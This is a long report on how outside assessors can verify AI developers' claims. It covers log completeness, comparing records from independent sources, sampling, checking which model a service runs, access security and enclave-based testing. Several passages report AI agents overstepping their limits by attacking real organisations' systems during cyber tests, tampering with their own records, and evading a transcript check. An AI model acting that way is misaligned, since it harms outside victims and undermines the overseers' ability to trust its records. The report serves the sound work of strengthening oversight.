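Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain shows when the software that writes the record is unreliable. They modified aider, a coding agent, so it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

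Ordinary software can leave gaps in the record too. SWE-agent, a widely used tool, accepts one command from the model at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved files showed that anything was missing. Agents can also interfere with their own records. METR found such interference, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

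An assessor can catch only some alterations by reading the evidence more carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Newer models may do better, but no person or model can detect an omission that leaves no trace.

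*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an agent's log is not enough to show that the log is complete if the agent can omit an action without affecting any independent record. Current agents often can. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails. In another, it also sends an unapproved one and leaves it out of the log. The log, its signatures and its hash chain are the same in both histories, so no method that relies only on the log can correctly confirm the company's claim.

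For the same reason, some claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. One authenticated email with no approval is enough to refute the company's claim, if the list of approvals is complete. Confirming it requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email. Some developers of logging tools acknowledge this limit. For example, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal because its recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

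### Comparing separate records

The best remedy for omissions is a record that the audited party doesn't write. Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. An auditor compares the agent's own log with the approvals on an authorisation server and the deliveries recorded by the mail gateway.

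The gateway logged four such emails from the agent's account. The first appears in all three logs with the same recipient and attachment hash, so it supports the claim. For the second, the agent recorded that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server has no record of approval. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, that email refutes the claim. The third is in the agent's log, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage move. Zhao and colleagues would leave that email undecided, since a missing record of approval doesn't show that nobody approved it. The fourth isn't in the agent's log, and the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it, because a person might have used the same account.

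Dai and colleagues tried this approach on real agents. They placed one separate recorder between each agent's software and the model, and another where the agent's commands reached the computer. They compared these recordings with the agent's own record. Anything found only in the outside recordings was an omission, and anything found only in the agent's record was an addition or a rewrite. The comparison identified all 28 of aider's false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed before the runs, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

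The method can miss some alterations. An agent's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the model-side recording can't reveal a change to it. In another experiment, software sent the model a false report that a failed test had passed, and the report entered the recording of the model's messages. The computer-side recording showed that the test had failed because it included the test program's exit code, which signals success or failure. Another model, given the rules and asked to evade them, did so by reusing a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. All 35 attempts worked until the researchers changed one line of the checking code.

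Two logs are much weaker evidence if the same organisation controls them, because it could edit both. Dai and colleagues therefore also obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their recording exactly. This check works less well when the developer under assessment is also the provider. In that case, the assessor can run the test software on its own computers and record each request and reply. This captures everything the assessor sent and received, but not what happened inside the developer's systems.

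### Sampling and compute accounting

An assessor with thousands of records can check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is defective, each random draw has a chance of 1 − *f* of missing the defects. The chance that *n* independent draws all miss them is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of records are defective, the chance that 300 draws include at least one defective record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only one record in 1,000 is defective, the chance falls to 26%, and the assessor would need about 3,000 draws to reach 95%. Drawing without repeats from a short list raises the chance slightly.

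The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, which is roughly Claude Sonnet 5's rate in the *Hearsay* test, the 95% falls to about 78%.

If a developer learns which records the assessor has chosen before handing them over, it can alter them. The developer should therefore publish a Merkle root of all the records before the assessor draws the sample. The assessor then picks positions in the tree, and the developer has to supply the record at each position with a proof that it was included in the published root.

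A sample cannot reveal records that are missing from the list it is drawn from. If a developer deletes its ten worst runs before building the tree, the assessor cannot find them, however many records it draws. A better method is to sample from an independent list, such as billing records or a gateway's log, and look for each item in the developer's records. Zhao and colleagues note that financial auditors test for completeness in much the same way, by tracing items from outside sources into a company's books.

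Compute accounting applies this idea to a whole company. An assessor works out how much computing the company's hardware could have done and compares that with the jobs the company has declared. For example, 1,000 AI chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the job logs cover 600,000 and records of idle time and repairs cover another 50,000, 70,000 are unexplained. They might come from sloppy records or from an undisclosed training run, and the assessor can't tell which from the total alone. A hidden run could also be too small to distinguish from normal error. Brundage and colleagues consider effective compute accounting technically challenging.

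They also propose safeguards that don't depend on logs, such as protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting concealment. When a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want assessors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. Otherwise a company could do better by withholding bad evidence than by sharing it.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

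If an assessor hashes a model's weights during a test and the developer later publishes the same hash for its released product, the match shows that the two files are identical. It doesn't show that the public service is running that file, because the developer's servers could load different weights. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which code is running, can show that the service is using the tested weights, if the developer supports it.

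Even a service that runs the right weights may use different settings, filters or tools from those the assessor recorded. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) treats what is being tested as a "served model instance", not the weights alone.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors at AAL-2 to develop statistical model signatures, which identify a model by patterns in its outputs. The assessor sends the same prompts many times to the version under test and later to the public service, then compares the two sets of replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes one way to do this. Software converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and measures the distance between the two sets. It then pools the replies and repeatedly splits them into two random sets. If the random splits rarely produce a distance as large as the original, the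 two services probably differ. Repeating the test over weeks can reveal a later change without access to the model's weights.

Such tests have found discrepancies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a third of the services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models deviated from the reference weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinguishable from those of the official service.

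*Ventor-QTest* points out that when there is a mismatch, text alone can't show which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. The provider may have substituted a cheaper model or just edited a hidden system prompt.

A match is even weaker evidence. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish four models from versions with lower numerical precision. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar ones had reached about 98% when telling entirely different models apart. A statistical comparison also failed when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the lower-precision version. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The researchers concluded that no software-only method was robust against a determined provider.

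Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method that detects low rates of substitution with few queries. It relies on the fact that an honest change of settings tends to shift all of a service's replies, whereas partial substitution adds a few replies that are very unlikely to come from the claimed model. The method would still find nothing if the provider recognised every test query and answered it with the claimed model.

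Assessors can do much better if they have a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a method that allows for the rounding differences that make exact reruns unreliable. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the sampling software adds random noise and picks the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same noise. For each token in the provider's reply, the verifier calculates:

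gap = (score + *T* × noise) for the verifier's token − (score + *T* × noise) for the provider's token

Here *T* is the temperature. The gap is zero when both choose the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens. Rounding errors usually produce small gaps, and a different model or lower precision produces larger ones. In the experiments, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. For one model, a small change in temperature was harder to detect when the honest servers used different types of chip.

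The need for a trusted copy limits who can use the method. Anyone with enough hardware can check an open-weight model, but only the developer or an assessor with access to the weights can check a closed one. A cryptographic proof that the provider ran the right computation would avoid this problem, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token on a small model.

For a closed model, an assessor can still take a signature during the test and compare it with one taken from the public service after release. They should send the later queries from ordinary accounts at unpredictable times and keep the prompts secret, so that the developer can't easily single them out. They also need to use the same settings for both signatures. An assessor who tested a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, should take another signature with the safeguards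 on. Otherwise, the public version may fail to match even if the developer has changed nothing else.

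## What security risks does an outside assessment create?

To check a developer's claims, an assessor may have to hold full transcripts, logs, internal documents and occasionally a trusted copy of the model. Each copy creates another opportunity for theft, and the assessor may be a small non-profit without a security team. The size of this risk matters because developers cite it when they limit access.

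Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped the risks for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 people, including developers, assessors and cybersecurity specialists, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations. Google supported the project. The work covers only closed models and excludes access by regulators and law enforcement. Much of it is informed opinion, because companies disclose few incidents and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

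### Seven kinds of risk

Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model. A thief might copy the weights, or might train a new model on the original's answers to a large number of questions, which is known as distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through OpenAI's ordinary interface. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. For example, an assessor who has read the training methods could describe them to a competitor.

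Model manipulation means changing the model, perhaps by fine-tuning it on poisoned data to plant a backdoor. The change affects everyone who later uses that version. A jailbreak or other safety bypass gets around the model's safeguards without changing the model, using a cleverly worded request or instructions hidden in a document the model reads. An assessor who finds a jailbreak creates a risk if the details leak before the developer fixes it.

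Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker, for example if an assessor leaves transcripts in a cloud folder that anyone can open. Credential compromise means that someone steals an assessor's password or API key (a string of characters that lets software use a model). Access persistence means that someone exploits access that outlasts the work, such as an account still active a month after the contract ended.

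Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these seven risks.

### The Access-Risk Matrix

The report's Access-Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A rating is high if the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if the contribution is indirect or limited. The authors based the ratings, which they call indicative, on research, public incidents and the experts' views. The ratings don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

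| Access to | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Safety bypass | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
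| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and test environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A dash means the risk was judged not applicable. Write access to a model's internals has the most risks rated high, because someone who can change a model can also remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. But every type of access carries some risk. Even an assessor who can only send queries could collect enough answers to help copy the model.

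Stolen credentials and lingering access make the other risks worse. Someone who steals a login can do whatever its owner could do, so a stolen white-box account is far more dangerous than a stolen black-box one. The report describes this as applying to every type of access, but its matrix marks stolen credentials as not applicable to tools and test environments. Yet the report lists login tokens under that heading and elsewhere names credential theft as a risk there.

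Evaluation data is the type of access most relevant to stored evidence, since it includes test results, methods and known weaknesses. The paper places it among the least risky types of access overall but rates it high for accidental exposure. That rating is reasonable, though the definition of "high" almost guarantees it, because people can accidentally publish test results only if they have them. The harm from a leak depends on the file. A transcript in which a model refuses to write a scam email is nearly harmless, but one with a working jailbreak could help thousands of people misuse the model. Leaked test questions might not help anyone attack anything, but they could make the test unusable.

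The matrix marks lingering access as not applicable to evaluation data. That is harder to defend, because a developer who closes an assessor's account still can't delete the transcripts from the assessor's backups.

### What has gone wrong

The confirmed 2026 incidents involving assessors do not fit the seven categories well. Hurel and colleagues concentrated on people who steal or expose things and largely set aside harm from a model's own behaviour. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models under test had used assessors' systems to attack outsiders.

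Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet from or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, the company whose configuration mistake came up earlier. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open. In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real website. The models took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it. The earliest incident was in April, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed until July. The two affected organisations that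 Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed either.

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the shared name affected tests for a few of its customers, but that it has no evidence that anyone breached customers' systems or leaked their data. Irregular has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's account is consistent with it, since the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. The victims were organisations that had no part in the assessment.

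AISI, a government assessor, had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026, ten of which included a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent created false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Its security team noticed the behaviour only when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

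Other cases are only analogies, because they involved contractors, suppliers or researchers rather than assessors. In April 2026 a small group in a private online chat gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. These accounts don't show that the vendor was an assessor.

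The group reportedly made its guess using information stolen from Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Reports that the thieves obtained customers' datasets were unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its data (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*). Assessors could suffer the same kind of attack, since they also rely on free software and may hold material from several developers at once.

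The closest precedent for a leak of weights came in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

None of these cases involved an assessor leaking a closed model's weights or a developer's trade secrets. That is weak reassurance, because companies rarely publicise such leaks and few assessors have held model weights.

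### Controls

Most of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend are standard in other industries. Least privilege means giving each account only the access its task requires, so an assessor who is counting refusals gets no access to model weights. Automatically expiring credentials end access on a set date, even if nobody remembers to revoke it. A hardware key is a small device that a person must plug in or tap to log in, so a stolen password is useless on its own. Hardware keys do little to protect API keys, because test software has to run without anyone tapping a device. Assessors therefore need to store API keys where neither the model nor an intruder in the test environment can read them.

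Session logging records what an assessor did, which helps establish, after a breach, what a thief saw. But the logs may reveal the assessor's secret tests to the developer. Vetting covers the people who will have access, and a security check covers the assessor's organisation before its work begins. A breach-notification clause requires each side to tell the other promptly about a break-in, so the developer can cancel keys before a thief uses them.

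Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls and share most of the rest between the two sides. Their list has no entry for model manipulation, even though write access is rated high most often. The nearest item is fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which they list under jailbreaks.

Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements can discourage this, but access controls can't stop assessors from remembering what they have already learned.

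After discovering the incidents in Irregular's tests, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It resumed them with a set of practices for assessors, published in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests should run without internet access by default, and the assessor should check this before each evaluation. The model should first try to escape from the test environment under close supervision, so that the assessor can fix any holes. The assessor should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement is false if someone has left a connection open, and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

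Anthropic also wants a monitor to watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds. This is difficult in cyber tests, where the model is told to attack systems. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real incident.

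### Costs and pretexts

Hurel and colleagues don't estimate what their controls would cost. Some are cheap even for a small non-profit. Hardware keys cost tens of dollars each, and the developer can set an account to expire. Staff are much more expensive. A security engineer paid $200,000 a year would cost between a third and two-thirds of the estimated price of an entire AAL-1 audit. If four developers each ran their own security check, the assessor would also have to answer much the same questions four times.

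Time may be an even tighter limit. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, so a day spent looking for holes in the test environment would use up a third to a half of that. The assessor can't do all of this searching in advance, because the model under test has to do some of it. Developers that want safer tests therefore need to allow more time. They also need their own staff to set up and supervise access, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may not have enough people with the right experience.

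Developers can also use security as an excuse to limit assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that developers can't safely share some technical infrastructure. Both claims may be true, but a developer could also make them to avoid scrutiny. If each developer sets its own security requirements and decides who meets them, it can turn away its most critical assessors.

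A developer's refusal to give an assessor access is more believable if the developer names a specific risk, explains why ordinary controls wouldn't reduce it enough, and offers another way to answer the assessor's question, such as letting the assessor read a sensitive document on the developer's premises. It is less believable if commercial partners already have the same access. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview, and David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that thousands of people could probably use it. A developer in that position would struggle to argue that ten vetted assessors sending queries to the same model were an unacceptable risk, though it could still reasonably refuse to give them the weights.

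A shared standard, checked by a body that neither side controls, would reduce repeated work and excuses. Hurel and colleagues recommend joint standards, but in May 2026 they found no international one.

### Destroying data and keeping working papers

Deleting evidence is an effective way to prevent its theft, but an assessor who does so can't defend a finding later. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require data destruction, and in the same part of their table ask assessors to have policies for storing and retaining transcripts. They don't say which should prevail. They also want contracts to forbid logging that could support distillation. An assessor's complete set of transcripts might look like such a log, so a broadly worded ban could prevent the assessor from keeping a proper record.

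Late discoveries are a strong reason to retain evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. The search picked up all four incidents and nothing else as serious. A 90-day deletion rule covering every copy would have erased the January transcripts by early May.

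A contract can resolve most of the conflict by setting separate rules for each type of material. Login details have no value as evidence, so the assessor should delete them as soon as the work ends. The assessor can return copies of weights and internal documents to the developer, provided it keeps their hashes and a note of what each one showed. It should keep its own working papers but move sensitive quotations to a restricted annex.

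Transcripts are the hardest evidence to handle because they are often both the most useful and the most sensitive. The parties could agree to keep them encrypted and offline for a fixed period after the report, long enough for someone to challenge it. The contract should suspend deletion if a dispute or incident arises during that time. When the period ends, destroying every copy of the encryption key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including any forgotten ones. The developer still has to trust that the assessor kept no unencrypted copy, since nobody can prove that none exists.

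Releasing evidence may also affect outsiders. The transcripts from Irregular's tests may contain login details taken from real organisations, and Anthropic initially planned to release only one transcript, lightly redacted, to protect the victims. Investigators can remove such details from working copies and keep one sealed original.

### Who should hold the evidence?

Someone other than the assessor can store the transcripts. The developer can store them while the assessor keeps a fingerprint of them, or both can give them to an escrow holder, an independent party that keeps material and releases it under agreed conditions. Software buyers already use escrow to make sure they can get a program's source code if its maker goes out of business.

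| Evidence held by | Who could leak it | Who could alter it | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The assessor's staff, or an intruder in its systems | The assessor, unless an outsider has a hash from the day of the test | The assessor |
| Developer, with a fingerprint held by the assessor | The developer's staff or an intruder; the developer could also read any secret tests in the files | Nobody without detection, if the assessor made the fingerprint before handing over the files | The developer, by refusing to produce the files or by deleting them |
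| Escrow holder | The holder's staff or an intruder, unless the files are encrypted | The holder, unless someone else has the hash | The holder, or anyone whose consent the contract requires |

Assessor custody suits ordinary black-box tests, where the transcripts are only moderately sensitive and the test questions need to stay secret from the developer. Developer custody suits weights and internal documents, which the developer has to protect anyway. The fingerprint reveals any change to a file but can't restore a deleted one, so the contract should allow an adverse inference if the developer fails to produce a file.

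Escrow is most useful when the developer has a strong reason to get rid of the evidence, as it might after a serious incident. But escrow costs more and adds another organisation that could be breached. A holder that stored unencrypted files from every leading developer would be an even more attractive target than Mercor.

Encryption can reduce this danger. The parties can split the key into three shares, so that any two shares can open the files but one alone reveals nothing. The developer, the assessor and the escrow holder each take one share and a copy of the encrypted files. An intruder who breaks into the escrow holder's systems then gets nothing readable, and the developer can't block a review by refusing to cooperate, because the other two parties can open the files without it. The developer therefore has to trust those two not to collude to leak the files.

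The arrangement also fails if the developer and the assessor both want to suppress the evidence, since the escrow holder can't open the files alone. If that is a serious concern, the contract could give a regulator a fourth share. Any two shares would still open the files, so the regulator and the escrow holder could open them together.

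## How can a system be tested without revealing its secrets or the tests?

Escrow and split keys protect evidence once it exists, but during the test one side usually has to expose something to the other. The assessor's questions reach the developer's servers if the developer runs the model, and the developer has to hand over the weights if the assessor runs it.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Each side has private information, *P*, and needs certain information from the other, *R*. The problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

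*P*(developer) ∩ *R*(assessor) and *P*(assessor) ∩ *R*(developer)

The first overlap contains familiar items: weights, training methods and details of the exact version. The second is less obvious because a developer doesn't need to read the test questions. It does want to know that the assessor is staying within the agreed limits, though, and the easiest way to check is to watch the queries. Some overlaps are easy to remove. A developer that doesn't want to explain how two versions of its model differ can give each an arbitrary ID number, which is enough for the assessor to tell them apart.

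Test questions lose their value when they get into training data, and this happens often. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another that found larger models gain more from such leaks. A developer can also game a test without reading the questions. One company privately tried 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best score.

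Assessors may want to hide their methods too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed and other readings to recognise official emissions tests, and ran with weaker emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software to recognise a test, since it usually knows which account belongs to the assessor.

However, keeping test methods secret from developers can make the tests less effective. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving assessors more access and information, even if assessors spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

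### Who can watch whom?

The oldest solutions are organisational. An assessor can work on the developer's premises and run tests on the weights without taking a copy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this "de facto white-box" access and considered on-site work the best format, but unfeasible at the time. METR's six days at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that it is feasible for a small team with a narrow task. However, the developer controls the building, the network and usually the computers, so it can record almost everything the assessor does.

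The developer can keep similar control at a distance by lending the assessor a laptop that records the screen and blocks copying. Someone could still photograph the screen, and the recording captures any test questions the assessor types.

In a clean room, people can read sensitive documents but can take out only notes that a reviewer has cleared. If the reviewer works for the developer, the developer learns what the assessor suspects and can strike out inconvenient findings by calling them trade secrets.

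Clean teams are common in mergers. Competitors can't freely share prices before the deal closes, so a small group, often outside lawyers and consultants, reads both sides' figures and reports only totals or conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, where a few members of the audit team read certain material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team has to rely on what those members report. The developer may also want them to avoid working with its competitors for a time, which is difficult for a small organisation with few specialists.

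Several assessors can also divide the work so that, for example, one examines the model and another examines the security of the servers. A leak from either then reveals less. But dividing the work makes the abstraction errors described earlier more likely.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the assessor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's ordinary interface | Every question and reply | Replies only |
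| Work on the premises | Questions, files opened, people met | Whatever the developer makes available |
| Monitored device | Everything on the screen | Agreed files and systems |
| Clean room | Who read what, and often their notes | Full documents, without copies |
| Clean team | Who is on the team, and anything it clears for release | Full documents for a few people, summaries for the rest |
| Divided work | Every assessor's activity | One part each |
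| Trusted intermediary | Agreed results | Agreed results |

Only the last arrangement hides the tests from the developer. A neutral intermediary receives both the model and the tests, so both sides have to trust it, and the developer has to give up some control. Government bodies are obvious candidates for this role. In July 2026 NIST opened a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Data owners submit tests, developers submit models, and NIST promises that nobody will train on the test data. The programme started with models that interpret images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

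How much an arrangement has to reveal also depends on what the assessor is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to do three audit tasks with varying amounts of access, data and computing. Data and computing mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access was decisive for detecting a developer that had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. For detecting lies by large language models, access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained, so the results may not carry over to commercial models, but they suggest that an assessor can sometimes accept less access in return for more queries.

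### Promises and canary strings

Most assessors still use the developer's interface and rely on the developer's promises, such as a "zero data retention" policy, which is a promise not to store prompts or replies. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers apply such policies to outside evaluations, and whether anyone could check if they did. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from commercial interfaces.

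Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) argues for something stronger than the usual promises of zero-logging and contracts, though it says these have long kept outside test prompts confidential. That may be true, but an outsider cannot confirm it. A developer can also break its promise by accident, for example if an engineer turns on a debugging log and forgets to turn it off.

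To help detect a breach, an assessor can put a canary string, a unique piece of random text, in every test file. An honest developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. The assessor can also give a later model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. If the missing half is 16 random hexadecimal characters, it has about 18 billion billion (16^16) possible values, so a model that completes it correctly has almost certainly trained on the string.

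A model's failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that the test hasn't leaked. The model may have learned from the questions without memorising the string, or someone may have deleted the string and kept the questions. Assessors can also write new questions of similar difficulty and compare scores. A model that does much better on the old questions has probably seen them. Giving each developer a different string helps trace a leak.

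An assessor could detect a leaked test prompt by planting a fake password in it and watching for anyone who tries to use it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which handles all its customers' requests in secure enclaves. If someone tries to use the fake password, the assessor knows that the prompt leaked, but not whether an employee or an intruder took it. By then the real test questions may have leaked too.

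### How a secure enclave test works

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read or change. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. A test in which neither side sees the other's material works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on the code, including which results will leave the enclave and who will get them.
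2. One of them starts the enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud computer. That party can turn the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. As the software loads, the machine hashes each layer, from the firmware up to the test program. The enclave also generates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the new public key.
4. Each side checks the report. The signature has to come from a genuine chip, the hashes have to match the agreed code, and the report has to include a random number that the side has just sent.
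5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights and the assessor encrypts the tests so that only this enclave can open them. If anything differs, they send nothing.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and tests in its protected memory, runs the tests and releases the agreed results.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the temporary key that encrypted its memory disappears.

The random number stops someone from presenting an old report from an enclave that no longer runs the same code. Putting the public key in the signed report stops an impostor from substituting its own key and intercepting the weights.

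A matching hash shows which program the enclave loaded, but not what that program does. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get exactly the same file, with the same hash. The assessor can then read the code or pay someone else to. The lowest layers come from the chip maker and are secret, so both sides have to trust that company.

Software can check the hardware automatically before releasing the decryption keys. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE. A key broker checks the hardware's report and sends the decryption key only if the report meets the developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw access later. OPAQUE tested this on real chips, but the public demonstration uses invented hardware reports, so passing it doesn't show that a particular machine is secure.

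The steps above require each side to show the other its code. Often a side is unwilling, because the code that runs a model can reveal the model's design. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and that none of these can send data out. The assessor can't see the order in which the operations run, but knows that the hidden code can't transmit the questions.

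### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first practical trial with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the team ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset, using an NVIDIA H100, a chip designed for AI, in Microsoft's cloud. Nothing in the trial was secret, since GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and the five rows stood in for AISI's confidential tests.

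Each organisation first provided a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents, and a researcher used these mock versions to write the test code. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code before the enclave ran it on the real files. With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, checking and approving. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

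Google and OpenMined announced a much more realistic trial in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI decrypted the replies, and its own staff judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

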